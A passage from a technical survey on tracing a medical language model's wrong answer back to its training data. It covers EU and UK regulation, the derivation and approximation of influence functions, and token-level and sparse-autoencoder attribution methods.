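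The table sorts the main provisions of the Act as adopted in 2024. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, while a deployer, such as a hospital, uses it.

| Provision | Main duty | What it concerns | Does it cover high-risk medical devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data governance | The provider examines the origin and suitability of the data, and looks for gaps and likely biases | Data as a whole | Yes |
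| Article 11, technical documentation | The provider records how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data | Data as a whole | Yes |
| Article 12, logging | The system automatically records events while in use | Individual events, without reasons | Yes |
| Article 13, information for deployers | The provider supplies instructions that help deployers interpret outputs, with details of the data where appropriate | Both | Yes |
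| Article 86, right to an explanation | The deployer explains a decision to the person it affects | Single decisions | Only if the use is also listed in Annex III |
| Article 53, training summary | The provider of a general-purpose model publishes a summary of its training content | Data as a whole | It covers the underlying model, not the device |

Article 13 is the most relevant to attribution. It requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", any technical ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider whose product can display influential training examples would have to describe that feature, but the article does not require other providers to build one.

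Before tracing the ibuprofen answer to training data, a developer needs the exact question, the answer and the version of the model that produced it. A good log could preserve all three, but Article 12 leaves much of the detail to the provider, and even a complete log would not show why the model gave that answer.

### What a patient can ask for in the EU

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affected them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. If an emergency department used AI to place a patient low in the queue, the department might explain that the system rated the case as less urgent because the patient's breathing and blood pressure were normal, and that a nurse accepted the rating.

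A patient who bled after taking ibuprofen would have no right to an explanation under Article 86 if the hospital had used an ordinary prescribing tool. The tool may be high-risk as a medical device, but Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. Even the triage patient, who does have this right, could not demand the training examples behind the rating, because the hospital can explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision without them.

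European data protection law gives people a separate right to information about decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result, a counterfactual explanation like those Brown and colleagues showed to clinicians. The right covers the affected person's own data, not the records used to train the model. It will often not apply in medicine, where a doctor usually makes the final decision.

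### The public summary of training content

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, including the large language models that many medical products depend on. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Providers use the Commission's template to report the main kinds of data, such as public datasets, licensed material, pages collected from the web, user data and text generated by other models. Most providers must also list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of text supplied.

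Such a summary could show that a model trained on a health forum, and a hospital might reasonably treat that as a warning. It would not identify the posts about ibuprofen or show that they affected any answer. A forum could supply a lot of text yet have little influence on medical advice, while a small fine-tuning dataset might have far more.

Companies that build medical products on another firm's model can generally obtain somewhat more information. The Act requires the model's provider to tell them the type and origin of the training data, among other technical information, with an exemption for some open-source models. They do not receive the data itself. Such a company could apply attribution to its own fine-tuning examples but would need the provider's help to search the pretraining text.

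### The United Kingdom and the international principles

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical software under device regulations from 2002, which set general standards of safety and performance. For machine learning, the agency has relied mostly on guidance and on principles it shares with other regulators.

In June 2024, the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They want developers to tell users about known biases and gaps in the training data, and to present information at the time and in the form that suits each audience. The principles are voluntary, and by including "when available" the regulators accept that a developer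 may not be able to explain how a model reaches its outputs.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a wider group, adopted ten principles of good machine-learning practice in January 2025. These also address the dataset. For example, they recommend that it represent the intended patients and that developers keep training and test data independent.

### Where attribution could help

Article 74 of the AI Act comes closer to tracing than any of the Act's disclosure duties. It lets market surveillance authorities obtain full access to a high-risk system's training, validation and testing data where their work requires it. An authority investigating the ibuprofen answer could search a device maker's fine-tuning data for the paracetamol example. But the article does not require the provider to say which examples influenced the answer, and in a large dataset the authority might find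 little without influence scores to narrow the search.

Attribution could also help manufacturers investigate failures. EU device law requires them to investigate serious incidents without delay, and FDA's quality rules require them to look for the causes of product faults and prevent them from recurring. If a hospital reported the ibuprofen answer, influence scores might lead the developer to the forum posts and the paracetamol example. The developer could then remove or counterbalance those texts and check other answers that depend on them. It could instead add an automatic check for drug interactions. That would probably protect patients sooner but leave the misleading association in the model, where it might affect advice that the check does not cover.

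Influence scores could also help providers meet Article 10, which requires them to examine training data for biases that could affect health and to make the data as complete and free of errors as possible for its purpose. No one can read billions of tokens, so a developer could use the scores to decide which examples to inspect first. This would work only for faults that someone had already noticed, because the method starts from a particular output. It would contribute little to showing that a dataset represents the intended patients, which mainly requires counting who is in it.

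Attribution is unsuited to the other duties. A developer can write a training summary or a model card from its records of the data it collected. A hospital can explain a triage decision from the patient's measurements and the notes of the staff involved. A list of influential training examples could make these documents harder to read and might expose patient records.

None of these rules sets a test for whether an explanation matches what produced an output. If a developer attached influence scores to an incident report, the regulator would have no agreed standard for judging them. Hospitals could set their own standard now that ONC is leaving so much to their contracts. A contract could require the developer to search for influential training examples after a serious error and show that retraining the model without those examples changes the answer.

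## Estimating how much a training example affected an answer

Retraining a fine-tuned model without one suspect record is often feasible, but the auditor first has to know which record to suspect. To find the origin of the ibuprofen answer, an auditor would have to work out, for every record in the training set, what the model would have said without it.

Directly measuring how much each training record affected an answer requires retraining the model once per record, with that record left out. If each fine-tuning run took an hour, testing MedQA's 12,723 English questions one by one would take about 530 days. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses a corpus of 365 million passages, so testing each passage this way would take 365 million pretraining runs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence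 Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of a single run in the millions of dollars for models of that time.

Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the finished model. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced them in 1974, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning.

### Deriving the influence score

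A record is either in the training set or not, which makes its effect hard to calculate. The derivation therefore asks how the model would change if the record counted slightly more or less. Training normally gives each of the *n* examples a weight of 1/*n* and looks for the parameters, written *θ*, that make the average loss as small as possible. Now give one example, *z*, an extra weight *ε*:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)\right]$$

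*L* is the loss on an example, and "arg min" means the parameters that make the bracketed expression smallest. Setting *ε* to 0 gives the original model, *θ*\*. At −1/*n*, the example is removed from training because the extra weight cancels its normal weight.

At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples balance and add up to zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i,\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

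A small increase in *ε* upsets this balance, and the parameters have to shift until the gradients cancel again. The size of the shift depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of these rates for the average training loss, with one entry for every pair of parameters. Differentiating the balance equation at *ε* = 0 gives the shift per unit of extra weight:

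$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The last step is to read off the effect on the answer. Let *q* be the doctor's question together with the answer under audit. Multiplying the parameter shift by the gradient of the loss on *q* gives the change in that loss. Removing the example means a weight of −1/*n*, so the two minus signs cancel:

$$L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n}\;\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

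Here *θ*₋z stands for the parameters after training without the example. The factor 1/*n* is the same for every example, so researchers usually drop it and call the rest the influence score. It has three parts:

- The test gradient, ∇*L*(*q*), shows which parameter changes would make this answer less likely.
- The training gradient, ∇*L*(*z*), shows which parameter changes would make the model worse at predicting the training example. Training on the example pushes the parameters the opposite way.
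- The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, converts that push into an actual shift, given how firmly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place.

A positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the answer, so the example helped the model produce it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention, while Koh and Liang use the opposite sign.

"Helped" means that the example made the measured reply more likely, even if that reply could harm the patient. The paracetamol example gets a positive score if the auditor measures the loss on the model's actual reply, "yes, that is safe", because it made that dangerous reply more likely. It would probably get a negative score if the auditor used the correct reply, "no, avoid it", instead.

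Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. One unusual text can easily change an association that few other texts support, but it has little effect on one that thousands support. In Koh and Liang's test with images of handwritten digits, leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training image with the same label as the test image look helpful, although many were harmful.

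### A worked example with four values

The arithmetic is easy to check on a very small model. Suppose a model predicts the same length of hospital stay for every patient and is trained on four stays of 1, 2, 3 and 6 days. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 3 days. Removing the 6-day stay lowers the mean to 2 days, so the actual change in the prediction is −1 day.

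For this loss, the gradient on an example is the prediction minus the true value. For the 6-day stay, that is 3 − 6 = −3. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by one for each extra day predicted. The estimated change is therefore ¼ × 1 × (−3) = −0.75.

For a test patient who stayed 2 days, dropping the 6-day stay lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0. The test gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, so the influence score is 1 × 1 × (−3) = −3. Dividing by four gives a predicted fall of 0.75. The sign is correct, because the 6-day stay did make the prediction worse for this patient, but the predicted fall is impossibly large, since the loss started at 0.5 and cannot go below zero.

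The formula makes two errors in opposite directions. Removing the 6-day stay leaves only three examples to determine the prediction, so the prediction moves further than the formula estimates. But the formula also assumes that the loss keeps falling at its initial rate, when it falls more slowly as the prediction approaches 2. Both errors shrink in larger datasets, where removing one record barely changes the prediction.

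The same calculation for all four stays gives:

| Stay dropped | Influence score | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | +2 | +0.50 | +0.89 |
| 2 days | +1 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| 3 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 days | −3 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

The formula ranks the four stays correctly, and an auditor looking for suspect training examples mostly needs that ranking. The most helpful example is the 1-day stay, because it pulls the mean down towards 2 more than the others do. A search for similar records would have picked the 2-day stay, because it matches the test patient exactly.

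### Replacing the inverse Hessian

A model with seven billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries. No computer can store or invert a matrix that large, and for a neural network the inverse may not exist. Most methods therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the curvature by treating the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this substitution as standard practice. The Gauss–Newton matrix never has negative curvature, so adding a small positive number to each entry on its diagonal, called damping, guarantees that it has an inverse.

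The matrix is still too large to invert directly, but the score requires only the product of the inverse and the test gradient, which can be reused for every training example. LiSSA, an older method, estimates this product through repeated corrections. Grosse and colleagues note that it often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Newer methods try to reduce this computation.

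Gradient similarity compares the test gradient with the training gradient and gives a high score if they point the same way. It leaves out the curvature, which amounts to treating every parameter as equally easy to move. The idea comes from TracIn, which adds up such comparisons over several saved versions of the model from different points in training. The form that takes the least compute uses only the final version.

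The curvature matrix can be written as an average of simple matrices, one for each training example. The average is hard to invert, but each simple matrix can be inverted with a short formula after damping. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore inverts the matrices separately and averages the results. This is an approximation. For example, the inverse of the average of 1 and 3 is 0.5, while the average of their inverses is about 0.67. Kwon and colleagues prove that the possible error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so the method suits LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains only small added matrices. A hospital that fine-tuned a model this way could use DataInf to search its own examples for the paracetamol text, but not to search the pretraining data for the forum posts.

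TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues developed, first divides each component of a gradient by its typical size, so that a few unusually large ones do not dominate. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It also reduces the weight of roughly 1,000 directions that the test questions have in common. On medical exam questions, these might reflect the standard opening that gives the patient's age and sex, which does little to explain why the model chose a particular drug.

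Finally, TrackStar scales all gradients to the same length. Otherwise, a few training texts with very large gradients would appear near the top of every list. However, the resulting score, between −1 and 1, only ranks examples and does not estimate how much the loss would change. An auditor could learn that the paracetamol example ranks above a forum post, but not whether removing it would lower the probability of the wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.7 or only to 0.89.

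K-FAC keeps more of the curvature. It treats the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, each gradient combines the input from the previous layer with the error signal passed back from the output. K-FAC assumes that these two signals vary independently, so it can replace the block with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, the full block has about 4 quadrillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 272 million in total.

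EK-FAC corrects part of the error from that assumption by remeasuring the curvature along the directions K-FAC found. Grosse and colleagues used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only for the layers that process each token separately. They treated the attention layers, where tokens exchange information, as fixed, and acknowledge that this probably misses some influence. The omission might matter for drug interactions, where the model has to connect two words.

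The methods also differ in how much work they need before scoring can begin:

| Method | What replaces the inverse Hessian | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing | None |
| DataInf | An average of separate inverses | A pass over the fine-tuning gradients; time and memory grow in proportion to layer size |
| TrackStar | Curvature estimated from compressed gradients | One pass over the training gradients |
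| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | One pass over the training data, then a decomposition of both matrices |
| EK-FAC | The same, with corrected curvature | A further pass; for the layer described above, about five times the memory of the layer itself |

### Storing the gradients

Even with a replacement for the Hessian that takes little compute, all of these methods need a gradient for every training example. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the gradients of 10,000 examples on a seven-billion-parameter model would take up about 140 terabytes. Each gradient has one number per parameter, so at two bytes a number it takes up 14 gigabytes.

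A developer can avoid storing gradients by recomputing them for each investigation, but doing this over a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining did. *LoRIF* (2026) treats this as a bottleneck separate from the curvature that better approximations of the Hessian do not remove.

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. In one, they selected the 10,000 training texts that shared the most distinctive words with the question and scored only those. They warn that this biases the results, because it excludes texts that are related in meaning but use different words. In the other, they processed many questions together. They compressed the gradients for these questions, kept hundreds in memory and compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. This works well for an auditor who already has a list of bad answers, but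 less well for a hospital that reports a new one every week.

Compressing the training gradients solves that problem because the developer can save them once and reuse them for every later question. The usual technique is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that comparing the short lists gives approximately the same results as comparing the full gradients. At two bytes per number, TrackStar's 65,536 numbers take about 131 kilobytes per example, so 10,000 examples take about 1.3 gigabytes. The full corpus of 365 million passages would still need about 48 terabytes, which is manageable for a large company but probably not for most hospitals. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) also aims to store gradients once for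 later use.

Ran and colleagues save more space by using only the model's output layer, where they found that gradients are largest. Their method, RISE, can calculate these gradients without working backwards through the rest of the network. Its stored index was up to 112 times smaller than that of RapidIn, an earlier method that also stores compressed gradients. However, RISE does not directly measure influence through the earlier layers.

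These choices can affect which texts an auditor sees. Sindlinger and colleagues compared ways of applying K-FAC and EK-FAC to the same model. The two methods produced almost the same rankings when applied in the same way, with correlations of at least 0.97. But processing questions together, as Grosse and colleagues did, gave rankings that correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from compressed gradients. The comparison used 16 pairs of test sentences for each of four grammatical patterns, so the exact figures are uncertain. The differences are still a good reason for an audit report to state both which method the developer used and how the developer computed the scores.

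### Assumptions that fail in practice

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reaches it, that the same data always produce the same model, and that removing one example is a small change. Better approximations don't make these assumptions true. Only the last one fails for the four-value model. The first three fail for a language model, although removing most single records is a small change.

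Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or to keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. The gradients then do not sum to zero, so the derivation's first equation does not hold. Stopping early also complicates retraining tests, because if a developer continues training a finished model without the suspect record, some of the change comes from the extra training rather than from the missing record.

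A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single minimum. A language model's loss has many low points, and training can end at a different one depending on where it started. The formula describes a small shift around one low point, but a model retrained from scratch may end at another.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) partly defends the influence-function formula by comparing it with unrolled differentiation, a method that follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of unrolled differentiation when training runs long enough, even if the loss is not convex. Unrolled differentiation tends to work better in experiments, but it takes more computation.

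Training is also partly random, because the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. Suppose a developer trained ten models with the paracetamol example and six called ibuprofen safe, then trained ten without it and four of those did. The example might have made the wrong answer more likely, but comparing one model from each group could suggest a large effect, no effect or the opposite effect. *f-INE* (2025) found that shuffling the training data alone made the scores from influence functions and two related methods inconsistent.

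Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose estimating how an example changes the whole range of outputs across training runs. They show that removing an example can make a model's outputs much more variable while hardly changing the average. Such examples also matter to an auditor, because a model that gives erratic advice about drug interactions is dangerous even if its average answer looks acceptable.

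Another problem is that the effect of dropping a group of examples can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the example with four hospital stays, dropping both the 1-day and the 2-day stay raises the prediction to 4.5 and the test loss by 2.63. The two predicted changes in the table add up to only 0.75. The actual changes from dropping each stay alone add up to 1.28, because the other stay remains in the data and limits the rise in loss.

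The same could be true of the several hundred forum posts about sore knees, so an auditor who checked them one at a time might conclude that none of them affected the answer. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* presents a scoring method meant to account for such interactions between examples in a group.

The formula also assumes that the rest of the training data would have stayed the same without the example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) studies cases where this is false because what a model learns affects the data it receives later. Similarly, scores computed on MedGemma's own training data would miss any record that affected it only through its teacher model.

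### What the formula estimates instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the formula and retraining part ways. They trained a range of small networks, removed one random example at a time, and divided the difference between the estimated and actual effects into five parts:

- **Starting point.** The formula starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from random parameters.
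- **Damping.** The number added to make the matrix invertible also holds the parameters close to their current values.
- **Unfinished training.** Retraining includes the effect of further progress towards a minimum.
- **Straight-line estimates.** The formula assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change in weight, which caused the errors in the four-value example.
- **Approximate inversion.** Methods such as LiSSA only estimate the product with the inverse matrix.

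The first three accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues do not regard these as calculation errors. They conclude that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to another question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It asks for the parameters that solve this problem:

$$\arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \varepsilon\,L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 \right]$$

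Here *θ*ˢ stands for the parameters of the finished model, whether or not training reached a minimum. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards worse performance on the example under investigation, and the third penalises moving far from the current parameters, with *λ* as the amount of damping. The question is how the answer would change if a developer made the finished model forget one example while changing everything else as little as possible.

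When *ε* is zero, the finished model is already the best solution, so it doesn't matter that training stopped early. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates the result that the damped formula is an exact influence function for this problem but only approximates retraining. On five small image classifiers, influence estimates correlated with the solution to this problem at 0.81 to 0.99, but with retraining from scratch at only −0.55 to 0.45.

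Bae and colleagues argue that answering the substitute question is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It may even be better than retraining, because it leaves out the effect of extra training. A developer searching for the paracetamol example would probably lose little by doing this instead of retraining.

The auditor's question is harder to replace because it concerns a model that never saw the example. Such a model might have learned to call ibuprofen safe from the forum posts instead, or it might have developed differently and given the right answer. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it covers only small changes to the finished model. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, and they did not test how well the substitute question reflects what training does. A high influence score is therefore a good reason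 to inspect a record or retrain without it, but it does not show that the model would have answered differently had it never seen the record.

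## Narrowing influence from training examples to tokens

An influence score covers a whole training record, so an auditor who finds a high-scoring record still has to work out which part of it mattered. A discharge summary can run to several pages, and the problem might come from one sentence that a doctor pasted in from a template.

The paracetamol record is short but puzzling, because its advice is sound. Suppose the patient writes, "I take warfarin. Can I have paracetamol for a headache?" and the doctor replies, "Yes, that is safe in ordinary doses." If the words "warfarin" and "safe" turned out to be responsible, the developer could suspect that the model had linked them regardless of the painkiller. The developer might then keep the record and add others warning about painkillers that are dangerous with warfarin. Deleting the original record would remove good advice and might leave the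 link in place.

Knowing the words would also help with large groups of records. If the same phrase stood out in several hundred forum posts, the developer could search for that phrase instead of reading every post.

### Splitting the score token by token

Apart from a rescaling, the loss on a training text is a sum over the tokens the model has to predict. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the influence score splits in the same way:

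$$\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)=\sum_{t}\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_t$$

Here *ℓ*ₜ is the loss at token *t* of the training text *z*, and *q* is still the question and answer under audit. If the doctor's reply about paracetamol had a total score of 2.0, the token "safe" might account for 1.6 and the other tokens together for 0.4.

Grosse and colleagues call each term the influence of an output token, and they estimate all of them quickly. They nudge the model's parameters in the direction that makes the audited answer more likely, with a correction for curvature, then measure how much more likely each token of the training text has become. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses a similar method, scoring each training token by the absolute difference in its log-probability between two updated versions of the model. Because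 the difference is absolute, the highlights don't show whether a token made the answer more or less likely.

Grosse and colleagues define two other scores. One splits the training update by the position in the text where each part arises. The other estimates a word's effect as input by slightly scaling its embedding, the list of numbers the model first uses to represent it. They compare all three scores on a 52-billion-parameter model that completed "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen", using a training text that contains the same sentence.

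| Score | What it measures | Word that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Update position | The part of the training update that arises at this token | "of" |
| Input token | The effect of this word as context for predicting later words | "water" |
| Output token | The effect of learning to predict this word | "hydrogen" |

"Of" stands out because the model predicts "hydrogen" at that word's position. Most of the heatmaps in the paper use update positions, which take the least work. In these heatmaps, the important word may be the one after the highlighted word. Grosse and colleagues found them useful for locating the sentence or passage that mattered, but learned little from whether an individual token's score was positive or negative.

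### Do the scores assume independent words?

In *Correcting Influence*, Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) argue that per-token scores are unreliable because they implicitly treat the tokens of a training text as independent, while words in real text are strongly correlated. They propose a different method, designed with healthcare in mind.

Splitting a record's influence score into token terms does not require the tokens to be independent. The gradient of a sum is exactly the sum of the gradients, so the terms add up to the record's score however strongly the tokens depend on one another. The derivation of influence functions does not require independent tokens either, since it only involves how the parameters shift when one record is given more weight.

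The objection is valid if a score is read as the isolated effect of one word. The model predicts "safe" from all the words before it, so deleting "warfarin" from the record would also change the gradient at "safe". The 1.6 is the effect of learning to predict "safe" in this context. Grosse and colleagues had already warned of a similar problem with their update-position scores, noting that if a model gathers information at punctuation marks, a comma could get a high score even though changing it would matter little.

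Medical questions pose a more practical problem. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional way to fine-tune a model on questions and replies, in which developers compute the loss on the reply and set it to zero on the question. "Warfarin" and "paracetamol" in the patient's question then have no term in the sum over tokens, although the model reads both. If the record is a multiple-choice question and the reply is a single letter, that letter receives the whole score.

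Chatterjee and colleagues found that giving the question some weight in training often produced a better model. The question's words would then have their own influence terms. But those terms would measure the effect of learning to predict what patients ask, not how the question shaped what the model learned about the reply, which is what the auditor wants to know.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that scores pairs of tokens, one from the training text and one from the audited text. It samples many slightly altered versions of the model and checks whether the losses on the two tokens rise and fall together. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method paired "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". It needs no Hessian and produces all the pairs at once, so it could show which word of a record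 goes with "safe" in the ibuprofen answer. But it also starts from the loss at each token, so it does not fill the gap for questions the model was never trained to predict.

The input-token score does cover the question, but Grosse and colleagues were not satisfied with it because they found no good definition of what it means to remove a word the model reads.

### Rewriting the model's internal state as features

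Yu and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to extract latent features from the model, divide influence among those features, and then map the result to words.

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one of the two models they used, the list has 2,048 entries. A single entry usually helps to represent many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder turns the list, *x*, into a set of features, *r*, of which only a few are active, and then rebuilds the list from them:

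$$r=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \tilde{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,r+b$$

The autoencoder learns the two matrices *W* and the offsets *b* and *c*. TopK keeps the *k* largest features and sets the others to zero. Training makes the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept, such as the names of blood thinners. Researchers also use such features to suppress misleading patterns in clinical notes, which does not require influence scores.

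Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the Llama model and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MedQA and on two sets of general-knowledge questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They then froze each model and trained autoencoders on its layers, with between 512 and 16,384 features and 64 to 256 active at once. From the middle half of the network, they chose the layer where inserting the autoencoder reduced accuracy the least.

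The layers above the inserted autoencoder receive the rebuilt list instead of the original, so they lose whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by 2.4 percentage points for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. Unless the hospital also runs the model with the autoencoder inside, the audit covers a slightly different model from the one that gave the answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids this by adding the missing part back, so the output stays the same until someone switches a feature off.

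The share of variation explained, the usual measure of how well an autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal state, can be misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), autoencoders trained on a larger Qwen model explained 99.96% of the variation. They missed 33% of the variation outside a single direction, but this barely lowered the total because nearly all the variation lay along that direction.

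### Influence on the upper layers

Yu and colleagues next divide the model's parameters at the autoencoder. They treat the parameters below it as fixed, so each training record always produces the same features. The parameters above it, *θ*₂, turn those features into an answer, and the influence formula applies to them alone:

$$P(r)=s^{\top}g(r),\qquad s=H_2^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_2}L(q)$$

Here *g*(*r*) is the gradient of the loss on the training record, *H*₂ is the Hessian for the upper layers, and *s* is the curvature-corrected gradient for the audited answer. *P* is the influence score of the whole record, using only the upper layers.

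The printed formula begins with a minus sign, which would normally make the score negative when the training and test gradients are closely aligned. But in the accompanying text, a positive score means closer alignment. The formulas here omit the minus sign, so a positive score means that the record made the answer more likely. Anyone applying the method should first check the sign on a record known to help.

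To find *s*, Yu and colleagues use up to 20 steps of the conjugate gradient method, which solves large systems of equations iteratively and needs only the Hessian's products with vectors. When they estimated the Hessian from four or fewer examples, many scores fell to almost zero, so they used eight. This made the calculation stable, but the Hessian should cover all the training data, and their MedQA training set has roughly 9,000 records.

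They also first narrow the records to the 1% to 10% whose gradients are closest in direction to the gradient for the audited answer. This filter ignores curvature, so it could discard a record that the full formula would have ranked highly.

### Dividing a record's score among its features

A score per feature is harder to define than a score per output token. The loss is a sum over tokens, but *g*(*r*) does not split into one term per feature because the upper layers combine the features.

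Yu and colleagues start from integrated gradients, a standard technique for dividing a result among inputs that interact. Imagine all the record's features at zero, then turn them up together until they reach their actual values. At each point on the way, the derivative of *P* with respect to a feature shows how fast that feature is changing the score. Adding up these small changes gives each feature its share:

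$$A_j=r_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial P}{\partial r_j}(\alpha r)\,d\alpha,\qquad \sum_j A_j=P(r)-P(0)$$

The variable *α* runs from 0, with every feature off, to 1, with every feature at its actual value. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the record's score and the score with all features off.

The integral takes many evaluations, so Yu and colleagues use only the derivative at the end of the path, where all the features have their actual values:

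$$B_j=r_j\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial r_j}(r)$$

A model with two features illustrates this shortcut. Suppose the upper part of the model computes a weighted sum of the features, and the loss is half the squared error. Both weights are 1, the features are 2 and 1, and the correct label is 1. The model predicts 3, so the error is 2. The gradient is the error times the features, which is (4, 2). Let *s* be (1, 0), which picks out the gradient's first entry, so the total to divide is 4.

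For these weights and this label, *P* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1) × *r*₁. Its derivative with respect to the first feature is 2*r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1, and with respect to the second it is *r*₁. At the point *α* on the path, the features are 2*α* and *α*, so the two derivatives are 5*α* − 1 and 2*α*. Their averages over the path are 1.5 and 1. Multiplying by the feature values gives 3 and 1, which add up to 4.

At the end of the path, the derivatives are 4 and 2, and multiplying them by the feature values gives 8 and 2. The first feature still ranks above the second, but the shares add up to 10 instead of 4 because the shortcut applies the final derivatives to the whole path, and both derivatives were smaller earlier.

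The order can change too. If the correct label is 3, the model predicts it perfectly, so the gradient is zero and the record has no influence to divide:

| Correct label | Total to divide | Exact shares | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 and 1 | 8 and 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 4 and 2 |

With a label of 3, the shortcut gives both features a positive score and ranks the wrong one first. This could matter in practice because Yu and colleagues pass over the training data four times, and by then the model may fit many records closely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that estimates from a derivative at one point hold only for small changes. It recommends using them to shortlist features, then checking the shortlist by changing those features directly. Yu and colleagues ran such tests and found that switching off the highest-scoring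 features changed answers more than switching off features chosen by simpler rules.

### The derivative swap

Even the shortcut would be slow if the developer computed it one feature at a time. The developer would have to calculate how the whole gradient *g*, which has one entry for every parameter in the upper layers, changes with each feature. With 16,384 features, this could take thousands of passes through the upper layers for every pair of training record and test question. With only 512 features, the passes still took about 30 seconds.

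Yu and colleagues avoid this by changing the order of the steps. The vector *s* does not depend on the training record's features, so multiplying by *s* before differentiating gives the same result as multiplying afterwards:

$$s^{\top}\frac{\partial g}{\partial r_j}=\frac{\partial\,(s^{\top}g)}{\partial r_j}=\frac{\partial P}{\partial r_j}$$

Because *P* is a single number, its derivatives with respect to all of its inputs can be found in one backward pass, the same procedure that produces gradients in training. In the two-feature example, that pass returns 4 and 2, and multiplying each by its feature gives 8 and 2. The calculation needs one backward pass to get *g* and a second to differentiate *P*, however many features there are.

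| Model | Feature by feature | With the swap | Part spent on *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | About 40 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
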